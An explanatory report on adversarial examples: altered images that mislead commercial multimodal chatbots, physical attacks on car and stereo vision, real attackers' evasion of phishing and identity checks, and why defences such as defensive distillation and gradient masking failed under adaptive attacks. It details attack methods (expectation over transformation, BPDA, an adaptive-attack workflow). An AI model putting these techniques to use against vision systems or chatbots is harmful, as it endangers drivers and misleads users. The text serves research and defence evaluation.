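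Even at 8/255 the alteration is sometimes visible, especially in high-resolution pictures. At 4/255, the celebrity attack almost never produced the chosen name. A wordy answer can also expose the attack. Grok recommended a pair of worn-out, unbranded shoes for their "Air Jordan styling", which might puzzle a buyer who can see the shoes.

The results also do not extend to every attack that uses images. Other researchers have created images meant to make a model break its rules or follow hidden instructions, but these transfer unreliably between models. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that misrecognition attacks exploit low-level visual features that many models share. Changing how a model responds to an image it recognises correctly presumably depends more on how its developer trained it.

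In February 2026 they reported the findings to xAI, which runs Grok, and offered to wait two months before publishing. Their paper says they received no response.

### Do other groups get the same result?

Other groups have confirmed that public encoders are enough to mislead commercial models, but they disagree about how often. Yuan and colleagues tested 1,000 randomly paired pictures, which answers the objection about hand-picking, but they used a budget of 16/255, twice Zhang and colleagues' usual one. They counted an attempt as a success if another AI model judged the victim's description of the altered picture similar enough to its description of the target. Switching on the models' extended reasoning changed the success rates by less than three percentage points, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that this is because the attack takes effect before the reasoning starts. They also ran four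 older transfer attacks, none of which succeeded more than 1% of the time against the commercial models, so success depends heavily on the method.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, tested their attack on 100 random pairs at 16/255. When the attacker prepared the pictures without querying the target, the attack succeeded on 93% of attempts against GPT-5, 81% against Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Allowing 121 queries per picture raised those rates to 97%, 85% and 70%. With queries, the attacker covers one patch of the picture at a time with a grey square, asks the target three questions about what remains, and uses the answers to decide where to concentrate the changes.

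Those percentages depend heavily on the scoring. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy required a similarity of at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and human judges agreed with 93.7% of the verdicts they checked. With a threshold of 0.5, close to the one Yuan and colleagues used, the rates with queries fall to 69%, 59% and 31%. The percentages depend just as much on the perturbation budget. At 8/255 and the 0.3 threshold, the attack still succeeded on 82% of attempts against GPT-5 and 46% against Gemini, but on no more than 5% against Claude.

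Claude's apparent resistance is hard to interpret. Both groups ran an older method, M-Attack, against Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same budget and number of steps. Yuan and colleagues measured a success rate of 42.1%, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured 9% despite their looser threshold. The groups used different sets of public encoders, which may explain the gap. A low success rate in one laboratory is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust, since another group's version of the same attack may do several times better.

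The comparison within Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's study is more informative for a company that hopes to protect a model by restricting access. Their 121 queries added only four to six percentage points, so blocking them would have weakened the attack very little.

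## Do attacks work on physical objects, and do real attackers use them?

In the attacks described above, the attacker can set every number in the input file. A car's camera or a face scanner takes its own pictures, so the attacker can only change what is in front of it, for example by putting a sticker on a sign or wearing odd glasses. Researchers have fooled many models this way. There is much less evidence that criminals do it, and researchers disagree about what that implies.

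### What a printed pattern has to survive

An attacker who prints an adversarial picture can't know exactly what pixel values the camera will record. The printer shifts the colours, the light changes, the sensor adds noise, and any change in distance or angle moves the edges to different pixels. In 2016, Alexey Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial pictures, photographed them roughly straight on with a phone, and found that they still fooled a classifier. Other groups then found that a change of viewpoint often stops such pictures from working, which suggested that real systems might be fairly safe.

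Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, overcame much of this difficulty with a method called expectation over transformation. The attacker optimises the average result over many conditions in which the camera might see the object. In symbols, the attacker looks for the altered colouring x′ that maximises

E_{t∼T} [ log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

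Here x is the object's original colouring, x′ is the altered colouring, and t is one set of conditions, such as angle, distance and light. T is the range of conditions the attacker expects, and E is the average over random draws from it. P(y* | t(x′)) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the attacker's chosen wrong label, y*, given the altered object under conditions t. Maximising its logarithm is the same as minimising the loss for that label. The second term penalises visible changes. In it, d measures the colour difference between the altered and original objects under the same conditions, and λ sets how much that difference counts.

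Nobody can compute the average over every possible angle and light, so the program estimates it:

1. Draw a batch of random conditions. Athalye and colleagues used 40 at a time for three-dimensional objects.
2. Simulate how the object would look under each one, and compute the gradient for the surface colours. Backpropagation works through the simulation because each pixel of a simulated view is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant.
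3. Average the gradients and change the colours slightly in the direction of that average.
4. Repeat with a batch that contains at least some new conditions.

Averaging favours changes that help from every viewpoint. Suppose brightening one patch of the surface raises the first term by 3 when the camera is on the left but lowers it by 2 when it is on the right. Brightening another patch raises the term by 1 from either side. The average effect is 0.5 for the first patch and 1 for the second, so the program gives more weight to the second.

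The best-known result is a 3D-printed toy turtle, coloured to make the Inception v3 classifier label it a rifle. Athalye and colleagues used a white-box attack and, for printed objects, also simulated camera noise and the printer's colour errors. In 100 photographs of the turtle from many viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82, gave another wrong label in 16, and recognised a turtle in two. It labelled a baseball, coloured to pass as an espresso, as an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs and recognised it in ten. It had recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time.

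An attack that must work under a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change. In Athalye and colleagues' simulations, the average colour change was about a hundred times as large for three-dimensional objects as for flat pictures. Physical attacks therefore often use patterns that people can see.

### From eyeglass frames to commercial cars

Vassilev and colleagues' NIST (2025) terminology describes several other early demonstrations that used objects a security system might encounter. Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer evade a face-recognition system or pass as someone else. Kevin Eykholt and colleagues made a classifier misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. The ShapeShifter attack targeted an object detector, which has to find a stop sign in a scene before naming it. Detectors are harder to fool because they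 examine many overlapping boxes of different sizes, and the pattern has to work in several of them at once.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car in real driving, even though the researchers had no access to the inner workings of its sign-recognition system. The paper describes this as the first successful physical attack on a commercial classifier.

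*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) describes the first large-scale measurement of these attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. Some published attacks worked every time against certain functions of certain systems, but overall success rates were much lower than expected. One likely reason is spatial memorisation, a common design feature in which the system remembers where it has seen a sign. If a car has already read a stop sign correctly during its approach, hiding the sign from later frames may have no effect.

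### Attacks on vehicles in 2026

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) surveys the attacks that researchers have tried on vehicle vision. Some need no printed pattern. One group used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the classifier labelled it as 80. An attack called GhostStripe uses LEDs that flicker too fast for people to notice. Many cameras record a picture row by row, so the flicker appears as stripes across the sign. Another group made reflective patches that are inconspicuous by day and disrupt sign recognition only when a car's headlights hit them at night. Other researchers designed posters for the road surface that make a detector report an obstacle where there is none.

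Gupta and Passerone rate the capability needed to attack a camera as low, because a printed patch may be enough. Attacking LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, takes a calibrated laser, and attacking radar takes programmable radio equipment. The rating doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. Several of the survey's examples used research detectors, a scale-model car or a driving simulator, and the 2024 tests suggest that many attacks would do worse against a commercial product.

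Some of the newest work concerns how stereo cameras measure distance. A stereo camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions, and software matches points between them. Nearby points shift more between the pictures than distant ones. The distance to a point equals the focal length times the gap between the lenses, divided by the shift. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a gap of 12 centimetres, a shift of 20 pixels puts the point 6 metres away. If the surface has identical stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, the software may match a stripe with its neighbour, measure a shift of 30 pixels, and calculate a distance of only 4 metres.

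*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, a University of Florida announcement from September 2026, describes work by a team led by Sara Rampazzi. In a driving scenario, the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then underestimated the distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. Even a small pattern can have this effect if it is in the right place. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models.

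Rampazzi notes that the same error can happen without an attacker, for instance at a fence with regular stripes. Conventional algorithms make it too, so machine learning is not the only cause. The team's defence for those algorithms detects repeated patterns and stops the software from matching them wrongly. For the AI systems, the team modified the models instead of training them on more examples of stripes.

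In *DepthVanish* (2025), Yun Xing and colleagues attacked stereo vision with printed patches. Repeated textures that misled the software in digital tests worked poorly in print. Adding regular gaps between the textures, which produced a striped patch, made the attack much more effective, and the patch then also fooled a commercial camera, an Intel RealSense. An attacker who can touch the camera can scratch a lens instead. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), researchers did this to one of the two lenses of a commercial stereo camera. In the area covered by the resulting streak of light, the camera reported a surface about 2 metres away when the real one was 21 metres away.

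All of these attacks aim to cause a single mistake, such as an emergency stop. *Beyond Crash* (2026) studies an attacker who drives near a vision-based self-driving car and tries to lead it onto a different route. The attacker has to keep influencing the car over many rounds of perception, planning and steering, while appearing to drive normally.

### What attackers have done outside the laboratory

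Researchers carried out every physical attack described above, as well as several attacks on security software. NIST mentions that researchers evaded Cylance's malware detector and Proofpoint's email protection, and adds that these demonstrations did not lead to attacks in the wild. NIST's prominent examples of evasion by real attackers involve face checks and phishing.

ID.me, which verifies people's identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People trying to claim pandemic unemployment benefits fraudulently wore masks, held up pictures or videos of somebody else, or used deepfakes, which are synthetic images or videos of a person. US prosecutors later said that a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. The figure of 80,000 includes only attempts the company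 noticed, so it doesn't show how many others succeeded. Few of these attempts were adversarial examples in the strict sense. A human checker would notice most masks, and a good deepfake might fool the human too.

The phishing case is closer to the research. A phishing page imitates a company's website, usually to steal passwords. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. They looked at pages from July 2022 that the detector was uncertain about and that human analysts therefore had to judge. There were 4,600 such pages according to NIST, but 9,000 according to the researchers' own slides. The researchers classed 100 of them as adversarial. This figure doesn't show how common evasion is because, according to the slides, the team examined only a small subset after setting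 aside the many pages unlike anything in the training data.

The tricks were simple. Of the 100 pages, 25 showed the company's name in a different style, 23 had a blurry logo, 20 used cropping and three used masking, according to the count reproduced in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024). Some pages combined several. Nobody can be sure that the criminals intended them, since a blurry logo may also result from carelessness.

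A phishing page has to fool the customer as well as the detector. Yuan, Hao and colleagues showed screenshots to 470 people and asked which pages were genuine. The researchers had made four kinds of altered phishing page that got past their own detector. Three kinds deceived people about as well as ordinary phishing pages did, but people recognised the fourth, which contained typing errors, more often. People also spotted evasive pages made by real criminals more easily than ordinary phishing pages, so the criminals may have lost some victims by evading the detector. The participants knew the study was about phishing, so they were probably more alert than people usually are.

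Drivers may also have a motive. Carscoops' *A Legal Plate Sticker That Fools Police AI Cameras* (2025) reports on a number-plate sticker that could still land its user in jail in Florida. The article is evidence that such a sticker exists, but not of how many drivers use one.

### Why would a criminal compute a gradient?

Gilmer and colleagues argue that a criminal usually has easier options. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag over it. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works against every model, from every angle and in any light. Car makers have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows signs down. Gilmer and colleagues therefore see no obvious benefit in a model that resists tiny perturbations but classifies ordinary signs less accurately. Similarly, they argue that a good prosthetic disguise can fool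 both the guard and the machine at a checkpoint, whereas the eyeglass frames fool only the machine.

Apruzzese and colleagues support this argument with evidence about what attackers do. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also looked at a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied entirely on their knowledge of the subject. A criminal in a hurry might well prefer the third-placed team's approach, but research papers usually report the number of queries and not the hours worked. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three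 gave any cost in money, and none counted human labour.

Attackers also often lack the access they need. Many real detectors combine several layers and don't show attackers their verdict, which makes query attacks difficult. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies this argument to network intrusion detectors. Outsiders can't see the detector's gradients, it isn't built to answer their queries, and they can't freely adjust one property of network traffic without affecting others. On this view, resource-intensive defences against gradient attacks add very little protection.

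### Does cheap evasion make the research irrelevant?

The sceptics have a strong case against treating small perturbations as the main threat, but their evidence does not show that the models are any safer. If cropping a logo is enough to confuse a commercial detector, attacking it takes even less skill than the gradient experiments suggest. The evidence does weaken the case for defending a detector only against small perturbations, since such a defence would not stop an attacker who crops the image.

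Computing gradients and guessing also differ less than the slogan implies. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) replies that an attacker without gradients could make random changes to a file, keep the best one and repeat. This is much the same search as one that uses gradients, but with a less efficient way of choosing each change.

The lack of recorded incidents is only weak evidence that none have happened. Victims are unlikely to report a picture that looks normal, and an investigator who finds an altered file may not be able to tell how the attacker made it. Apruzzese and colleagues discuss whether real attackers compute gradients in their slides, and conclude, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

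Zhang and colleagues, who misled commercial chatbots with altered pictures, concede that simpler tricks have often worked just as well for attackers. They argue that this changes when people ask a chatbot about a picture they can see. A sticker or a crop would warn the user, so the attacker gains from an alteration that nobody notices. This partly answers Gilmer and colleagues' challenge to name a real product whose attacker needs indistinguishable changes, but a shopper who has never seen the original photograph of a watch can't compare the two, so the altered one only has to look ordinary. Zhang and colleagues report attacks from their own experiments and do not document any criminal use of the method.

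## Why did so many published defences fail?

Researchers have put a great deal of work into stopping attacks that compute gradients. Between 2016 and 2020, Nicholas Carlini and co-authors re-tested 33 published defences and detectors with new attacks. Only two proved as robust as their inventors had reported. The earliest case shows the causes most clearly.

### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a defence that changes only the way a network learns. It relies on softmax, the final step that turns class scores into probabilities. Their version first divides every score Z by a number T, the temperature:

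softmax(Z, T)ᵢ = exp(Zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ/T)

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Run it on the training pictures and record its probabilities. For one handwritten digit these might be 80% for "7" and 20% for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design, at the same temperature, to reproduce those probabilities instead of the plain labels.
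4. Put the second network into use at T = 1.

Papernot and his co-authors hoped the softer labels would make the network less sensitive to small changes in the picture. The success rate of the attack they tried fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. They also found that distillation could shrink the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distillation also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

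That same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, showed why the gradients were so small. During training, the software divides the network's scores by 100, so the network learns to produce scores about 100 times larger. In step 4, the software no longer divides them. If the correct class leads by 5 in an ordinary two-class network, the wrong class has a probability of about 0.7%. In the distilled network, the lead is 500 and the probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷. The computer rounds both this probability and the gradients to zero.

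The attacker can fix this by dividing the scores by T again when computing the gradient. Dividing every score by the same positive number leaves the highest one highest, so the network's answer doesn't change. For the same reason, switching the temperature back to 1 in step 4 cannot have removed any adversarial examples. With this correction and two smaller adjustments, the attack produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of the digits, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network.

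A month later, Carlini and Wagner published the attack that works on raw scores and so avoids the rounding problem. It succeeded on every picture they tried. They also trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found practically no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the size of the change an attacker needed. In the original tests, raising the temperature over that range had reduced the success rate of the attack used there from 91% to 0.5%, so the higher temperature had blocked that attack without making the network any harder to fool. Dividing the scores by T did not make the fast gradient sign method work, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

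### Ten detectors

Other researchers tried to detect and reject altered pictures instead of classifying them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such detectors from the first seven papers on the subject. They considered three kinds of attacker: one who doesn't know that the detector exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how it works but not its parameters.

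Six of the ten defences did much worse than their inventors believed, even against an attacker who didn't know they were there. A detector by Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues, which examines the inner layers of the classifier, caught 99% of examples from simple attacks such as the fast gradient sign method. Against the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, and it also rejected 28% of unaltered pictures. They found this detector very hard to train, so its inventors might have done somewhat better.

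An attacker can evade a detector by treating "altered" as one more class. A ten-class classifier and its detector then form a single network with eleven classes, in which "altered" gets the highest score whenever the detector would reject the picture. The attacker runs the usual attack on this combined network, aiming for a class such as "truck". If "truck" gets the highest score, the picture has fooled both the classifier and the detector.

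Kathrin Grosse and colleagues built a detector of this form, and it caught 98.5% of the altered digits when the attacker did not know about it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the combined network, they succeeded every time, with changes only 10% larger than those needed to fool an undefended network. An attacker who trained a copy of the detector on different pictures and attacked the copy succeeded against the original 98% of the time.

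Some detectors relied on accidental features of the data. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel found a clear statistical difference between ordinary and altered digits. Carlini and Wagner traced it to the edges of the pictures, which are almost always pure black in the originals and slightly lighter after an attack. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no such border. Another detector used the values in the network's last hidden layer to measure how typical a picture was. On CIFAR-10, the altered picture scored as *more* typical than the original 80% of the time.

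The best of the ten detectors, by Reuben Feinman and colleagues, was the only one that Carlini and Wagner considered not completely broken. It switches off random parts of the network, classifies the same picture many times, and rejects it if the answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner's first attack failed because the detector still caught 60% of the examples. They then searched for a single change that fooled several of these randomly reduced networks at once, which worked 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the change had to be about five times larger than without the detector, but people still could not see it.

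### Three ways to spoil a gradient

In 2018 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's main conferences, accepted nine papers that argued for robustness against white-box attackers without proof. Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested all nine for *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Seven relied on gradient masking, which hides or spoils the gradients without removing the adversarial examples. The new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. One of the six was a detection method that its inventors had not meant as a defence. Because the sample covers every paper of its kind at one conference, it is better evidence of how often defences failed than a sample the attackers chose would be.

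Athalye and his co-authors used the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that follows from a defence's design, and they found three forms of it.

**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes a step, such as rounding, that has no useful slope. Attackers can instead use the slope of a similar, smoother function, as the next part explains.

**Stochastic gradients** come from defences that use randomness. Cihang Xie and colleagues resized each photograph to a random size and placed it at a random position in a larger frame, which allows 12,528 combinations. A gradient computed for one combination is a poor guide to another. Xie and colleagues called an attack on so many combinations "computationally impossible", but expectation over transformation, the averaging method used to make the turtle that was classified as a rifle, needs only a random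 sample of them. It defeated the defence even when an attack had to fool the classifier ten times out of ten to count as successful.

**Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when a defence repeats a calculation many times. Two of the nine defences used a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic pictures, to "clean" each input in many small rounds. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes from every round. Over 50 rounds, halving the slope each time leaves less than a quadrillionth of it, while multiplying it by 1.5 each time makes it more than 600 million times larger.

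An attacker can get around these defences by searching only among pictures that the cleaning would leave unchanged. The attacker writes the picture as x = h(z), where h is a smooth function chosen so that cleaning h(z) returns h(z), and then adjusts z. The gradient now has to pass through h only once. Athalye and his co-authors tried this on Defense-GAN, which replaces each handwritten digit with the closest one its generative model can produce. They found adversarial examples among the digits the model can produce, which perfect cleaning would not have changed, but the actual cleaning was imperfect and changed them enough to spoil the attack. A different attack then succeeded 45% of the time, which makes Defense-GAN the defence that was only partly broken.

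### Backward pass differentiable approximation

Chuan Guo and colleagues proposed several ways of transforming a picture before classifying it, including reducing its number of brightness levels. Suppose such a defence rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 32. Values of 99, 100 and 101 all become 96, so the slope of the rounding step is zero. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of successive steps, so this zero makes the whole gradient zero.

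Rounding pixel values to the nearest multiple of 32 does not remove the adversarial examples. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8 cannot affect a value of 100, because everything from 92 to 108 rounds to 96. But raising a value from 110 to 118 makes it round to 128 instead of 96, so the network receives a change of 32. If the values are spread evenly, the attacker can change how about a quarter of them round in the direction he wants. A quarter of 32 is 8, so on average the attacker can change the rounded picture as much as the original.

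Rounding therefore behaves, on average, like a step that leaves the picture alone and has a slope of 1. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) uses this fact:

1. Round the current picture as the defence would, run the network on the result and compute the loss.
2. Backpropagate from the loss to the rounded picture. This part of the network is ordinary, so it yields a useful slope for every rounded value.
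3. Pretend that the rounding step has a slope of 1, and use the slopes from step 2 as the slopes for the original, unrounded values.
4. Change the unrounded picture a little in the direction of those slopes, bring it back within the budget, and start again.

The smooth substitute gives slightly wrong slopes at each step, so the attack usually needs more steps than normal, but the errors largely average out. The forward pass must still use the real rounding. When Athalye and his co-authors used the substitute in both the forward and backward passes, the attack on some defences became much weaker or failed completely, because it was then aimed at a different network from the real one.

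The method also works on other troublesome steps if the attacker can find a smooth function that gives similar results. Thermometer encoding, by Jacob Buckman and colleagues, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The attacker replaces each digit's sudden switch from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp.

The table gives the accuracy under attack that the inventors reported for four of the defences, and their accuracy under the new attacks. The defences were tested on different pictures and budgets, so the figures can be compared only within a row.

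| Defence | Form of masking | Reported | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Guo and colleagues' strongest transformations | Shattered and stochastic | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and placement | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (cleaning with a generative model) | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

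The thermometer paper already contained a warning sign. Its own white-box attack left accuracy at 80%, while a transfer attack reduced it to 67%. The white-box attack should have been stronger, but it missed adversarial examples that the transfer attack found. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists other signs of masking, such as a single gradient step working better than many, random noise finding errors that gradients miss, or some images still being classified correctly however large a perturbation is allowed.

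Adversarial training, in the version by Mądry and colleagues, had the claim that held up best. It trains a network on freshly generated adversarial examples, and it kept an accuracy of 47% at a budget of 8/255. A variant by Taesik Na and colleagues also survived, but its claim was much weaker, at about 15% accuracy for half that budget. They had tested it with the Carlini–Wagner attack from the start, so their reported accuracy had little room to fall.

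### Thirteen more, most with adaptive tests

These failures led more researchers to test their defences against adaptive attacks before publication. Almost none of the defences in the 2017 study had been tested this way, compared with about a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether the newer defences were more robust as a result, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen from three leading conferences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They reduced the accuracy or detection rate of every one, though in some cases only partly. The developers of twelve confirmed the results, and the remaining team did not reply. The thirteen were chosen to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't mean that every defence of the period was broken, but the paper does report on all the defences initially selected.

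One of the thirteen defences masked gradients on purpose. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) knew about the earlier failures and asked, in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, whether adversarial examples could be "evasive rather than eliminated". Most networks pass every positive value in a layer on to the next, but each layer in theirs passes on only its k largest values and sets the rest to zero.

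Suppose k is 2 and a layer computes the values 5.00, 3.01, 3.00 and 1.00. It passes on only the first two. If a tiny change to the picture raises the third value to 3.02, the layer passes on the third instead of the second, and the next layer multiplies it by different weights. This makes the output jump, which can cause more jumps in later layers. Xiao and his co-authors proved that in a wide enough layer with random weights, such jumps are so dense that nearly any small change to the input crosses one. They also expected BPDA to fail, because they knew of no smooth substitute for the network and the errors of any substitute would build up from layer to layer.

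The design was tested against several white-box attacks and a transfer attack, which *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes as weak and not adaptive. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, its reported robust accuracy was 13.1% after ordinary training and 50.0% after adversarial training.

Tramèr and colleagues first ran projected gradient descent for 400 steps instead of the original 20 to 40. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. When they plotted the loss near a picture, it looked like an irregular staircase. The gradient gives the slope of the stair the picture is on, which doesn't show whether the whole staircase goes up or down. So at every step they computed gradients for 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the picture and followed the average. After 100 steps, the robust accuracy was 0% for the first network and 0.16%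 for the second.

That attack takes two million gradient computations per picture, nearly as many as it takes to train a small CIFAR-10 network. The defence increased the computation an attack needs, but it also ruined the adversarial training. A network of the same type with only adversarial training has a robust accuracy above 40%. Adversarial training works only if the attack used during training finds the network's errors, and here the masking probably prevented that.

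### A detector and an ensemble

*The Odds are Odd*, by Kevin Roth and colleagues, proposes a detector that checks how a classifier's scores change when random noise is added to a picture. If the picture really shows a cat, the noise should hardly change the lead of "cat" over the other classes. The detector rejects the picture if the noise reduces that lead too much. Roth and colleagues reported that it caught 71.4% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

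Tramèr and colleagues worked out why the defence detects the usual attacks. Projected gradient descent produces examples in which the wrong class has an abnormally large lead, and adding noise cuts that lead sharply. Examples from the Carlini–Wagner attack barely cross the decision boundary, so noise easily pushes them back. The defence's inventors had tried an adaptive attack that allowed for the noise, but its examples still had excessively large leads.

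The successful attack gives the target class an ordinary lead over the other classes. To make a cat pass for a dog, the attacker takes an unaltered picture of a dog, notes the network's score for every class, and changes the cat picture until its scores match. This fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the examples. A more elaborate version of the detector, which uses ten kinds of noise, caught 10%. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the matching over random noise, the detection rate fell to 0%, lower than the rate at which the detector rejected unaltered pictures.

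An ensemble by Gunjan Verma and Ananthram Swami failed for a more mundane reason. Each of its networks answers a different yes-or-no question about the image, such as whether it belongs to a particular half of the classes. The answers form a code, and the ensemble chooses the class with the closest code, so an attacker should have to change several answers at once. Verma and Swami reported a robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 57% at a budget of about 8/255, and nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5.

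The second figure is impossible, because a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every picture into the same plain grey square. The ensemble can give only one answer for that square, which is right for about one picture in ten. Tramèr and colleagues traced the fault to a series of logarithms and exponentials in the program, which lost numerical precision and spoiled the gradients. Removing the unnecessary operations brought the accuracy at 8/255 below 20%. Running the attack towards each of the nine wrong classes in turn, from five random starting points, brought it below 5%.

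### Why the inventors did not notice

An attack can fail because there is no adversarial example to find or because the search isn't working. A table of results looks the same either way, and inventors of defences naturally favoured the first explanation. Many of their defences blocked one search method but left the model's errors in place.

Some reported results should have raised doubts on their own. Mitali Bafna and colleagues reported over 75% accuracy on handwritten digits after an attacker had changed up to 55 pixels, although other researchers had shown that changing 25 pixels can be enough to make people read a different digit.

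Often the attack used to test a defence stopped too early. Tianyu Pang and colleagues trained an ensemble whose members were meant to make different mistakes, tested it with ten steps of projected gradient descent, and reported 48.4% accuracy at a budget of 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues needed no special insight into the defence to lower that figure. They made each step three times as large, and accuracy fell to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% when they also made three attempts per picture. A different attack, which starts from a badly distorted picture and works back towards the original, reduced it to 0%.

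Adaptive tests also failed when inventors reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without working out what their own defence required. Another team led by Pang blended each input with randomly chosen pictures before classifying it. The team tested this defence by generating several adversarial examples and averaging them, but averaging the results of failed searches doesn't produce a successful one. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged over the blended pictures at every step of the search. Accuracy under attack fell from about 57% to 43.9%, close to the same network's 42.5% without blending.

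As Tramèr and colleagues say, a broken claim does not prove that the idea behind it is worthless. They had expected one of the thirteen defences, a set of detectors that Xuwang Yin and colleagues built with adversarial training, to withstand their attacks. The attacks reduced its robust accuracy from 55% to 37%, but adding more steps and starting points lowered it by only about another percentage point.

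The work of Tramèr and colleagues also suggests that a standard set of attacks cannot replace someone who studies the particular defence. AutoAttack, the set behind the RobustBench ranking, had already been run on four of the thirteen defences they examined. It only partly succeeded against two of those four, which they broke completely by hand. It also cannot be applied directly to many other defences, such as those that reject suspicious pictures.

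## Why do faulty robustness claims still get published?

Public instructions for testing a defence have existed since at least 2019, yet in 2024 a leading computer-security conference accepted a defence whose reported accuracy was mathematically impossible. Faulty claims still get published partly because a proper test is a small research project that someone has to start again for every new design, and partly because hardly anyone gains from repeating someone else's published test.

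### How to attack a new defence

According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, work on an adaptive attack starts once the defence is complete. If the inventors later change the defence, someone has to design an attack on the new version.

Tramèr and colleagues, who weakened thirteen defences in this way, describe how they went about it. In outline:

1. Read the paper and the source code, looking for reasons why the inventors' own attacks might have failed.
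2. Find the components that do the work. A complicated defence often depends on one or two parts, and an attack on those can be both simpler and stronger.
3. Choose a loss for the attack to maximise.
4. Choose a search method. Projected gradient descent is the usual one, but a black-box attack can do better when the gradients are useless.
5. Run the attack, work out why it fails where it does, and change the loss or the search method.

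Choosing a good loss is hard. Suppose a defence consists of a classifier and a detector, and the attacker maximizes the sum of two scores, one for fooling the classifier and one for evading the detector, where a positive score means success. A picture that scores 10 and −1 has a total of 9, but the detector catches it. A picture that scores 1 and 1 gets past both, but its total is only 2. Even a perfect search would therefore return the first picture, and the attack would fail. Tramèr and colleagues found losses with this kind of fault in many of the original tests.

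Their attacks were simpler than the inventors' adaptive attacks in every case. They added complications only when a simple version failed, because flaws are easier to see in a simple attack.

The tester also has to combine the results picture by picture. If one attack fools the network on half of the test pictures and a second attack fools it on the other half, each alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%. An attacker would use whichever works on each picture, so the correct figure is 0%.

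### Telling a weak attack from a robust model

A tester who finds no adversarial examples needs to check whether the attack is able to find them. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes trying the attack on a task where they are known to exist. The tester retrains the last layer of the defended network on an artificial two-class problem, built so that every test picture has an adversarial example within the perturbation budget, and then runs the original attack. If the attack misses these examples, its failure on the real task doesn't show that the network is robust.

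In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021) sorted the ways a gradient attack can fail and devised six indicators that a program can compute to detect these failures. They tested the indicators on more than 15 models and also found two previously undescribed kinds of failure, both of which affected popular attack software.

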